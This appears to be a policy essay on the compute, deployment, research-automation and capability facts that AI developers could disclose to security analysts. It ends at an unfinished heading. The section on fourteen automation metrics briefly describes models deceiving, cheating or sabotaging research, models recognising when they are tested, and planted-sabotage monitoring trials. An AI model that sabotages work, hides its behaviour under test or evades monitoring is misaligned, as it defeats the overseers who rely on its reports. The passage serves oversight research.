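Even a short disclosure can help outsiders estimate a developer's computing power. OpenAI published its total power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from the last figure. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia sold, after a delay for installation. It also allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts covers whole buildings and not just computers. As a check, it makes a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two estimates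 for 2024 agree less closely, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

The main evidence about Anthropic's computing power is a leaked memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. The memo estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the difference, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its total capacity.

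How a developer divides its computing power among uses is harder to estimate than the total, and what outsiders know comes mostly from leaked accounts. Epoch AI cites press reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on serving its models, and $1 billion on research compute whose cost it spread over several years. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that research and development compute came to about $5 billion in all. In another analysis, it estimates that only about 10% of that went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers.

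Final training runs account for only a small share of a developer's spending. If most of the spending goes on finding out which methods work, a competitor that learns those methods can copy the result for a fraction of the cost.

GPT-5 shows that the size of the final training run can mislead when considered alone. OpenAI had trained each new generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that this trend implied 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, and that its smaller run seemed to confirm headlines about the death of scaling. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than even its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

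This is because training methods changed. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new reasoning techniques made extra post-training so useful that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer using the old method spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, while one using the new method gets the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and didn't have time for the experiments needed to apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5.

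Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute nearly doubled, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so an analyst who watched only the final training run would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was slowing down. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, because post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth would then require more total compute.

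A developer that publishes a compute total should say what it covers. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, for example, the small model's figure looks low unless it includes the large model's compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants developers to publish how they divide their compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and commercial use. It thinks the sensitivity of these figures is manageable, but it doesn't want a law to require developers to publish them.

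### Efficiency, prices and how fast others catch up

A lead lasts only until others can obtain enough computing power to match the capability, and when that happens depends largely on algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. That would require about 330,000 chips, assuming the same chips, utilisation and 100-day run as in the first example. The table shows what the same capability would require in three years at different assumed rates of algorithmic improvement.

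| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute after three years | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 98,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 12,000 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 330 |

At the slowest rate, the capability stays with a few companies and the richest states, while at the fastest, a university could build it. This rate affects predictions of who will have advanced AI more than any other fact about computing power, and outsiders disagree about what it is.

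One reason is that the answer depends on the test. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving from reasoning methods is based on limited data and varies by benchmark. Another is that savings may not hold at larger scale. The LessWrong post on model size reports a three- to sixfold gain for "sparse" models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, over ordinary ones. But it also expects the large models of 2028 to run short of training data, and says it is unclear how much of the gain would remain.

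It is also hard to tell from test scores whether a developer has found better methods or copied a stronger model. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 used 100 to 200 times less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Some of a follower's savings in compute can come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A state that depends on distillation can follow the leader but will struggle to overtake it. The leader can also slow that state down by restricting access to its models, which wouldn't work against a state with better methods of its own.

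Developers can measure gains in training efficiency better than outsiders because they can train small models with last year's methods and this year's, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. A developer could publish the ratio without describing the methods. IFP asks for a breakdown of progress by source, with distillation and algorithmic improvements listed separately.

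The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance is easier to follow, because developers publish their prices. But according to Epoch AI, these prices have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the performance level. A task that cost $1 million would cost about $110,000 a year later at the slow end and about $1,100 at the fast end. Prices also include a profit margin, which a company can cut to win customers, so a price war can look like a technical advance. Developers could also share how much chip time a defined task takes and how that has changed.

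Open-weight models provide the most direct measure of how AI capabilities spread. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can use its capabilities, and nobody can revoke that access. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that any frontier capability would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

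Some capabilities may spread more slowly. A model may match the leading model from a few months earlier on public tests but still be far behind it at finding submarines, for which no public test exists. Measuring a developer's lead from the public release also understates it, by four months if the developer had already been using the model internally for that long. Outsiders can't see when a model was first ready, but developers could share that date.

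### National Inference Compute

To compare how much use countries can make of their models, Pruet and colleagues propose a metric called National Inference Compute, which is the sustained rate at which a country can produce tokens, or some other useful output, at a given quality. In its simplest form it is:

number of chips × utilisation × tokens per second per chip

Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. They don't give the share of capacity in use or the output per chip, so this calculation assumes both. If 40% of the capacity is in use at any time and each working chip produces 200 tokens a second, the country produces 400 million tokens a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹³ a day. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, it produces about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ a day.

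Pruet and colleagues also write that in one day American chips could produce several times the text of all the books ever written. If humanity has written 130 million books of 100,000 tokens each, the two results are about 3 and 13 times that total, so the assumptions are at least roughly right.

The chip count is the best-known term. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses company accounts and other public sources to estimate the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Chip counts need to specify the type of chip, since one GB200 has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s.

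The speed per chip is far less certain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimated that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, could together have served between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025. The estimate assumed a single model similar to the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and was calibrated against real measurements. The fortyfold range comes from the length of the requests. Longer requests take up more memory, so each chip can handle fewer at once. Outsiders' estimates for a closed model, whose size they don't know, will be at least as uncertain.

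Holding quality fixed is the hardest part of comparing token output. A billion tokens from a model too weak to solve a problem can't replace a million from one that can solve it. Even two models that can both solve it may need very different numbers of tokens. Suppose one country produces 3.5 × 10¹³ tokens a day and its model needs a million tokens for a certain design task. It can complete 35 million of these tasks a day. A rival with a fifth of the output can complete just as many if its model needs only 200,000 tokens per task, although someone comparing the two countries' chips would have called the first five times stronger.

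Developers constantly measure the missing figure, throughput at a stated quality, because it determines their costs. They could usefully report how many tasks one chip completes in a day, specifying the task, the success rate, the typical length of a request and the type of chip. A government could multiply that number by its own estimate of the chips in each country to estimate how many such tasks each country could complete in a day. It would need to request new figures often, since Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity more than triples every year, partly because chips become more efficient.

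### Compute Mobilization Latency

A country may have plenty of computing power but be unable to use it in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues therefore propose a companion metric, Compute Mobilization Latency, which is the time from a political decision to use computing power for a national purpose until that capacity is online. They don't estimate it for any country.

A hypothetical example shows why it could matter how quickly a country can redirect its chips. One country has five million chips but can redirect only 10% of them within a week. Its rival has one million but can redirect 80%, because its data centres already work closely with its armed forces. After a week, the rival would have 800,000 chips available and the first country would have 500,000. After three months, the order would probably reverse. A single latency figure would not show this change, so it would make more sense to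 report how much capacity a country could redirect within a day, a week and a month.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the world's 16 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A US president who wanted the chips these developers use would therefore have to deal with the cloud companies' contracts and other customers as well as with the developers.

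A developer can share how long it takes to stop a training run safely, how quickly it can move customers off a cluster, and whether its models run on more than one make of chip. Anthropic's compute includes chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which may make its work easier to move in an emergency. Governments would have to add the legal and security steps themselves. Drills would test the combined information better than questionnaires would.

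### Ranking the compute facts

On the three-part test for what is worth sharing, the compute facts rank roughly as follows.

| Rank | Fact | Could it change a decision? | What outsiders know | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute needed for a fixed capability, and how fast it falls | Yes, it limits who can catch up | Disputed | Years, for the rate |
| 2 | Throughput at a stated quality | Yes, it shows what a country's chips can do | Uncertain by a factor of up to 40 | Months |
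| 3 | Split between research and customers | Yes, a sudden shift could be a warning | Rough yearly figures from leaks | About a year |
| 4 | Mobilisation latency | In a crisis | Almost nothing | As long as contracts and hardware stay the same |
| 5 | Planned capacity | Yes, it sets the warning time | A good deal, for large American sites | Two to three years |
| 6 | Compute of one model's final training run | Rarely by itself | Within a factor of 3 to 31 | Until the next model |

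Mobilisation latency would rank higher if developers could supply all the information about it. Planned capacity matters as much to analysts as anything ranked above it, but satellite images and permits already reveal much of it. Training compute for a single model ranks last, although it is the figure people request most often. It is more useful when a developer reports it consistently for each new model, along with the compute used for experiments.

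The order of priority would be different for Chinese developers. Public databases cover their data centres less well, and smuggling makes their chip stocks uncertain. A reliable figure for total and planned capacity would therefore help a foreign analyst more than a precise measurement of throughput.

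## Facts about deployment and the automation of AI research

Computing power limits what a developer could do with AI, but how the developer uses AI depends on which models it runs, who may use them and how closely people supervise them. Satellite images cannot show any of this. AI research may be the use that matters most to security analysts, because AI systems that help to build their successors could leave rivals less time to react.

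### Why release dates mislead

Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that frontier companies use their best models internally for weeks before releasing them. An analyst who dates a capability from a model's release will therefore date it too late. The error is probably largest for dangerous capabilities, since those give a developer the most reason to delay release.

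In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), for example, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI had used the same model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. So the model was doing research mathematics by September at the latest.

Even this case gives only a minimum for the delay. The manuscripts don't show when staff began using the model, how much computing power each proof took, or whether the model is equally good at engineering. Analysts know about the model because OpenAI wanted people to see the results. A developer that used such a model only to speed up its own research would have much less reason to announce it.

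A delay before public release matters more when progress is faster. Progress is often measured by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. IFP cites a doubling time of roughly seven months for software engineering tasks. At that pace, if a developer's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, their time horizon is about 1.3 times as long as outsiders can measure. If they are six months ahead, it is about 1.8 times as long. With a doubling time of four months, the ratios are 1.7 and 2.8.

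Delays can also make gradual progress look abrupt. Suppose a company's internal models improve by five points on some test every month, but it releases nothing for six months. Outsiders see no change for five months and then a jump of 30 points. A rival that uses releases to judge whether AI improves gradually or in leaps would wrongly conclude that it improves in leaps. According to the argument about early strikes, that is the more dangerous of the two conclusions.

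The reason for a delayed release matters too. A company might hold a model back because its safety tests are unfinished, it lacks the chips to serve customers, or a government has asked it to. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, a foreign analyst who sees an American company stop releasing models can't tell whether it has technical problems or has a finished model that the government won't let it release.

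### What developers could report about deployment

A developer could correct most of these errors by sharing two dates for each model, when staff began to use it routinely and when it was released publicly, along with the reason for the gap. Both dates are easy to define and don't reveal how the model works. Analysts would then no longer have to guess the usual delay, and they would notice if it grew from weeks to months.

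Analysts would also need to know how much better the internal model is than the public one. IFP wants companies to report the difference between the two models' benchmark performance on every metric they track. The comparison would mean little unless both models had the same tools and the same amount of computing power. It should also use a version of the internal model without the safeguards that make public models refuse dangerous requests, because otherwise a score on a hacking test could reflect how often the model refuses rather than what it can do.

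Outsiders also don't know how many agents a developer can run internally. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's code. Suppose each chip produces 200 tokens a second and each agent uses 50. The developer can then run 400,000 agents at once if it sets aside 100,000 chips for them, but only 40,000 if it sets aside 10,000. An outsider who knows the developer's total number of chips still can't tell how many are set aside for agents.

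Agents also differ in what they may do without human approval. A hundred agents that can launch training runs and change the company's security settings might deserve more attention than ten thousand that write code for people to check. Analysts should therefore ask for the number of agents at each level of permission rather than a single total.

Who has access to restricted versions of a model affects the balance between attack and defence, because a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from the AI governance research institute GovAI, says a key question is whether defenders can use such capabilities before harmful uses spread. A list of the organisations with early access would help answer it. Three months of early access would make a later public release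 less dangerous if it went to the companies that run power grids and write operating systems, but if it went only to one country's intelligence service, that country's rivals would have reason to worry.

Developers can see only part of how governments and critical sectors use their models. They can count accounts and tokens, but may not know what a defence ministry does with the output, especially on a classified network. IFP proposes that the National Security Agency, which intercepts and decodes foreign communications for the United States, share data on how much AI helps its operations. The data would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Developers' records of use by hospitals, banks and utilities are more useful. A state considering sabotaging a data centre should know whether hospitals depend on the models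 running there, because an attack intended only to set back AI research could kill patients.

### How research automation could shorten warning time

AI research and development (AI R&D) includes proposing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. AI systems can take over parts of this work, and the better models that result can take over more. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress accelerates even without new data centres, whose construction outsiders would notice.

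Suppose a rival needs 12 months to harden its networks and disperse its forces, and the leading developer would need 24 months at today's pace to reach a decisive capability. The rival can wait a year before starting. If automation triples the pace of research, the leader needs only eight months, and the rival will be four months too late even if it starts today. The rival therefore needs to know that the pace has changed, but not how the new methods work.

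*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". The report describes a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an extreme acceleration was, but most agreed that it was possible, could happen in secret inside a company, and deserved preparation now.

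The main reason for doubt is that automating most of a job may not speed it up very much. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, delays the work.

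| Share of the work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Limit, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | None |

Rising automation speeds up research only modestly until the automated share nears 100%, when small increases make a very large difference. Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on the speedup tenfold. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that one remaining human task, such as choosing the direction of research, could hold progress back even when most measures of automation are already high. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing those measures.

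To extrapolate from a rising percentage, analysts therefore also need to know what work people still do, how long it takes, and whether AI systems are getting better at it.

### Why benchmarks don't settle the question

Forecasters often divide the skills needed for AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Most public benchmarks test software engineering. Chan and colleagues add that real research involves vague goals, longer timescales and coordination between projects, and that models may have seen some of the test questions in training. Rising scores therefore show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

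Evidence on research taste is starting to appear, mostly from the companies themselves. IFP describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The result is striking because the work required proposing hypotheses as well as testing them, but it covers only one problem and two people, and the company that sells the models ran the experiment. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that AI will carry out more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup would depend heavily on which tasks made up the remaining 1%.

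AI's effect on work inside a company can be larger or smaller than test results suggest. Toner and colleagues cite a well-known study in which AI tools slowed programmers down in some cases. But they argue that frontier companies are better placed than most users to benefit, because their staff know the models' weaknesses and build models with their own work in mind. An employee at the workshop said that he had used internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone. Another researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. These accounts are credible, but large speedups on well-chosen tasks can add little to overall productivity. If a task takes 5% of a researcher's week, doing it three times faster speeds up the whole week by less than 4%.

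### Fourteen ways to measure automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research inside companies. Some measure how much of the research AI does and how fast AI improves. Others measure the "oversight gap," the difference between how much supervision the research needs and how much it gets. This gap also matters for security because a government that finds a poorly supervised AI agent in its networks might mistake it for a foreign attack.

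Five of the metrics come from experiments. One is the performance of AI systems on research tasks, such as replicating a published paper or picking the better of two ideas. Improvement on this metric means that AI could do more of the work, but doesn't show that it already does. Another metric compares teams of people, AI systems alone, and mixed teams on the same tasks. If AI systems alone begin to match the mixed teams, people are adding little. These trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers, and results from different years are hard to compare because the participants differ.

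The third experiment tests supervision. The company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its working environment, for example by planting a hidden flaw in some code, and measures how often its monitoring catches the attempt. A higher detection rate suggests better supervision. The fourth experiment measures how often models deceive, cheat or sabotage in tests without being told to. More of this behaviour means the research needs closer supervision, but a low rate is only weakly reassuring, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

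The last experimental metric is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. Of the 14 metrics, it is the most direct measure of whether AI is improving faster. One would expect a large and lasting rise in this rate of decline if automation were accelerating research, but better data or larger training runs could also cause it.

Two metrics rely on surveys. A company can ask staff how much faster they work with AI, how many hours it saves them, and whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Anthropic has published an answer to a question like the last one for Claude Opus 4.5. If safety teams report smaller gains than the teams that build more capable models, safety work may be falling behind. However, people judge their own productivity poorly, and they may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does all of it.

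The other survey would cover high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power between teams, and whether to deploy a model. For each decision, the people responsible would record whether AI supplied the options, provided analysis, or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. A rise in AI's role would suggest that automation had spread from routine coding to strategic choices, which could otherwise limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. Staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

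Three metrics track daily operations. Software could record how researchers spend their time, and a shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. Companies could take random samples of AI-written code, analyses and training logs, and record how carefully people reviewed each one and what defects turned up later. If defects become more common under the same level of review, the oversight gap is growing. Finally, a company could count real incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert its research. This count could rise because models behave worse or because monitoring has improved, so it is hard to interpret without the sabotage experiments.

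The remaining four metrics describe the organisation, including the number of researchers and how widely their performance varies. A falling headcount could indicate automation, but headcount could also rise for years beforehand, because AI makes each researcher more valuable until it can replace them. The division of computing power is a better indicator. If internal agents take a growing share while customers' share stays flat, the company is probably using AI for more of its own research.

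Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking compute costs as a percentage of all R&D spending, which should rise as machines replace paid staff. This percentage is easy to calculate, but it can mislead because it also changes with the price of compute. If a company spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, compute makes up 80% of its spending. If the price of compute then rises by half, that figure goes up to 86% even though nobody has automated anything.

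The final metric is a list of what AI systems may do with and without human approval, such as changing production code, starting training runs or opening sensitive data. Written rules can differ from practice, for example if a manager approves every request too quickly to review it properly. But a rule change happens on a specific date, so it is a clearer warning sign than a gradual rise in a percentage.

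The table gives Chan and colleagues' ratings of how practical each metric is and how sensitive companies would find it.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Comparison of people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Share of planted sabotage caught | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Misbehaviour in tests | High | Low to moderate |
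| Fall in compute for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff survey on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-written work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Real subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Headcount and spread of performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
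| Division of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Only AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the division of computing power get the highest sensitivity rating, because they reveal strategy and resources. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for both, along with subversion incidents and the compute share of spending, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They don't rule out publishing these figures, and they encourage outsiders to estimate the division of computing power from public sources.

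The best combination of measures for judging warning time would probably be how researchers spend their time, the share of computing power that goes to internal agents, and the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. The first two would show whether AI is doing the work, and the third would show whether that work is producing faster progress. If Chan and colleagues are right, developers consider only the division of computing power highly sensitive. Permission lists would add a warning that doesn't depend on a trend.

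Many of the 14 measures are lagging indicators, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They track automation that has already happened, so an alarming figure may leave little time to act. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation if they feared government intervention or overstate it to impress investors.

### Whether more data would resolve the disagreement

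At the CSET workshop, participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards very high levels of automation, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works and each can interpret the same facts as consistent with its own view.

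This is a serious objection to spending much effort on disclosure, but it applies to some facts more than others. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.3 to the view that AI progress will accelerate sharply. If both groups expected AI to take over most coding, learning that it has done so leaves the probability at 0.3. But suppose a marked speed-up in algorithmic efficiency has an 80% chance of appearing within two years if the first group is right, and a 30% chance if the second is. Seeing it would raise the probability to 0.53. Developers should prioritize facts on which the two groups make different predictions, and it would help if the groups wrote those predictions down first.

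Toner and colleagues recommend collecting better indicators, which they divide into measures of broad AI capability, benchmarks specific to AI research, and signs of how far AI companies have automated their own research. Information about the last group currently depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

IFP builds on the CSET report in its own list of five categories of information that companies should share:

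1. General capabilities and the science of AI, including how models perform on long or messy tasks and how much extra capability a given increase in resources brings.
2. Capabilities needed for AI research, from debugging code and designing chips to setting a team's priorities.
3. Each company's actual use of AI in research, including the size of the tasks it delegates, how often people step in, and how the jobs of its research staff are changing.
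4. How the company manages the risks of automation, and what incidents have occurred.
5. The documents that describe how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution.

The third category matters most for warning time. It includes one useful measure that is not on Chan and colleagues' list, the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones. A company might let AI design 90% of its experiments but give them only 10% of its computing power, because researchers still trust their own ideas for the experiments that need the most. If that share rose to 60%, it would be strong evidence that AI had acquired research taste, which is hard to measure with benchmarks.

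IFP and Chan and colleagues disagree about how widely companies should share these facts. IFP prefers voluntary publication for most of them, as it does for the division of computing power. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the general science already, and that the public interest in company-level facts outweighs commercial secrecy. It makes an exception for some new breakthroughs. But it reports that federal and state laws require very little disclosure in the first three categories, so a company can publish favorable figures and withhold the rest.

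### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI R&D led by its Claude models. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate who led each piece of work.

A company's models may be biased when rating their own importance, but the February figure limits how much of the rise this could explain. If the rater wrongly credits Claude with a fixed share of the work that people led, that share can't be much above 1%, or the February figure would have been higher. So if the rater applied the same standard in both months, most of the rise is real. A newer rater with looser standards, or a change in the kind of work the company recorded, could still have inflated the rise. Outside experts could check for both by rating a random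 sample of tasks from each month.

The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

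These statements don't show which company is further ahead. Anthropic reported a share of the work done at the company, while OpenAI reported that a system can do a certain type of task, which could be true whether the system did 2% of OpenAI's research or 50%. OpenAI's definition also leaves out poorly defined tasks, while Anthropic's index covers all of its AI R&D. "Leading" a task under supervision and completing one under direction may describe the same division of labour or very different ones.

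The two statements also don't show that AI is improving faster. According to IFP, independent testing by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in capabilities as of August 2026, whereas Anthropic's testing suggests that its Mythos models have set a steeper trend. Both results could be right if the tests differed, or if Mythos was a one-time jump. Another possible explanation is that the speed-up is too small to notice easily. Under Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work and gave no help with the rest, research would go at most 1.35 times faster. On an index that normally rises by 15 points a year, that would mean a gain of about 10 points in six months instead of 7.5. The true effect could be larger, because Claude presumably also helps with tasks that people lead.

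### A common definition

Analysts could compare how much of their research companies have automated only if the companies used the same unit of measurement. Suppose that in one month a company's AI systems lead 60 tasks that would each take a person one hour, and its researchers lead 40 tasks that would each take ten hours. AI leads 60% of the tasks but only 13% of the work measured in human hours. If this company reported the first figure and another company with the same division of work reported the second, the first company's research would appear far more automated than the other's, although the two were equally automated.

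Hours of skilled human work seem to be the best unit, because they give more weight to large tasks and match how METR measures time horizons. They also have a weakness, because AI may do things no person would have attempted, such as running ten thousand minor experiments. Companies should therefore report the share of computing power as well as the share of hours.

The definition would also need fixed levels of human involvement. From most to least involved, a person might direct each step, approve a plan and check the result, only check the result, or look at the work only if something went wrong. Each level needs a test that a rater can apply to a log, such as whether a person changed the plan after work began. The score must also account for failures, so that an agent that leads 100 tasks and completes 30 doesn't get the same score as one that completes 90.

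Finally, someone outside the company would have to rate a sample of the work, using the same instructions at every company. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect data under standard procedures. The rater would see confidential research, so this would cost more and carry more risk than a survey. But a few hundred randomly chosen tasks from each company might be enough. With 400 tasks and a true share of 26%, sampling error would be about four percentage points either way, which is small compared with the rise Anthropic reported.

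### Quarterly reports to the government

A law could impose a common definition on companies that might not agree on one themselves. ARI's August 2026 blueprint would require large developers to report confidentially each quarter on the automation of their AI R&D, with auditable metrics and an account of how people oversee the work. They would also have to report any material change within four business days. The government would publish only an annual industry-wide summary, and could order an examination if it had cause for concern.

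The blueprint's safety rules would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company couldn't avoid the rules by using a model only internally, because ARI counts internal use as deployment. The compute threshold is weaker protection, since better algorithms could let a developer train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. ARI therefore wants the regulator to revise it regularly.

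*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that an ARI framework would let the US government see more of how AI is used to develop new models. At the time, a task force led by Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

The four-day rule is the most important part of ARI's blueprint for warning time. A quarterly report can be three months out of date when the next one arrives. If research runs at three times its old pace, those three months contain as much progress as nine months used to. For the rule to work, the law would have to list the changes that count as material. Good candidates are the first time AI systems are allowed to start a large training run without human approval, and a doubling within a quarter of the computing power used by internal agents.

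ARI's plan would give officials much better information than they have now, but it would do little for analysts in universities and institutes, who would see only one industry-wide summary a year. These analysts would learn more if the government also published, after each model's public release, the dates when internal use began and when the model was released. Competitors would learn very little from the dates by then, and analysts could use them to work out how far their knowledge usually lags behind the frontier.

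## Facts about what models can and cannot do

Analysts need to know what a model can do, as well as when its developer began using it. Developers usually report test scores in a system card, the document on tests, risks and safeguards that accompanies a new model. Each score comes from one version of the model doing one set of tasks, with particular tools and a particular amount of computing power. Changing any of these can change the score by more than a year of AI progress would.

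A capability report would be more useful to security analysts if it contained:

- success rates at several inference budgets, from what a small group could pay to what a state could pay
- the length of task that the model completes at 50% and at 80% reliability, with the margin of error
- the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other effort that testers put into getting the best out of the model
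- how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, and who those people were
- what the model did when it failed, including any cheating
- results with safeguards on and with safeguards off

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, already combines task length, reliability and comparison with humans. METR pays skilled professionals to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

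The two lengths can be very different. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon matters more to an attacker who can fail and try again, while the 80% horizon matters more to an army that wants AI to plan its fuel deliveries, though the army may find even 80% far too low. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

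Retrying a task also helps less than the average success rate suggests. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But when METR's GPT-5 agent attempted tasks close to its time horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with repeated attempts, it would therefore complete only about two-thirds of the tasks. A report should give results for each task, so that analysts can distinguish a model that is unreliable on every task from one that consistently completes some tasks and fails others.

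The human times are longer than a regular employee's would be, because METR's contractors come to each task without that employee's background. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. So a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced sonar engineer does in a day.

The measurements become very uncertain at the top of the range. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. The headline figure of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

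### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

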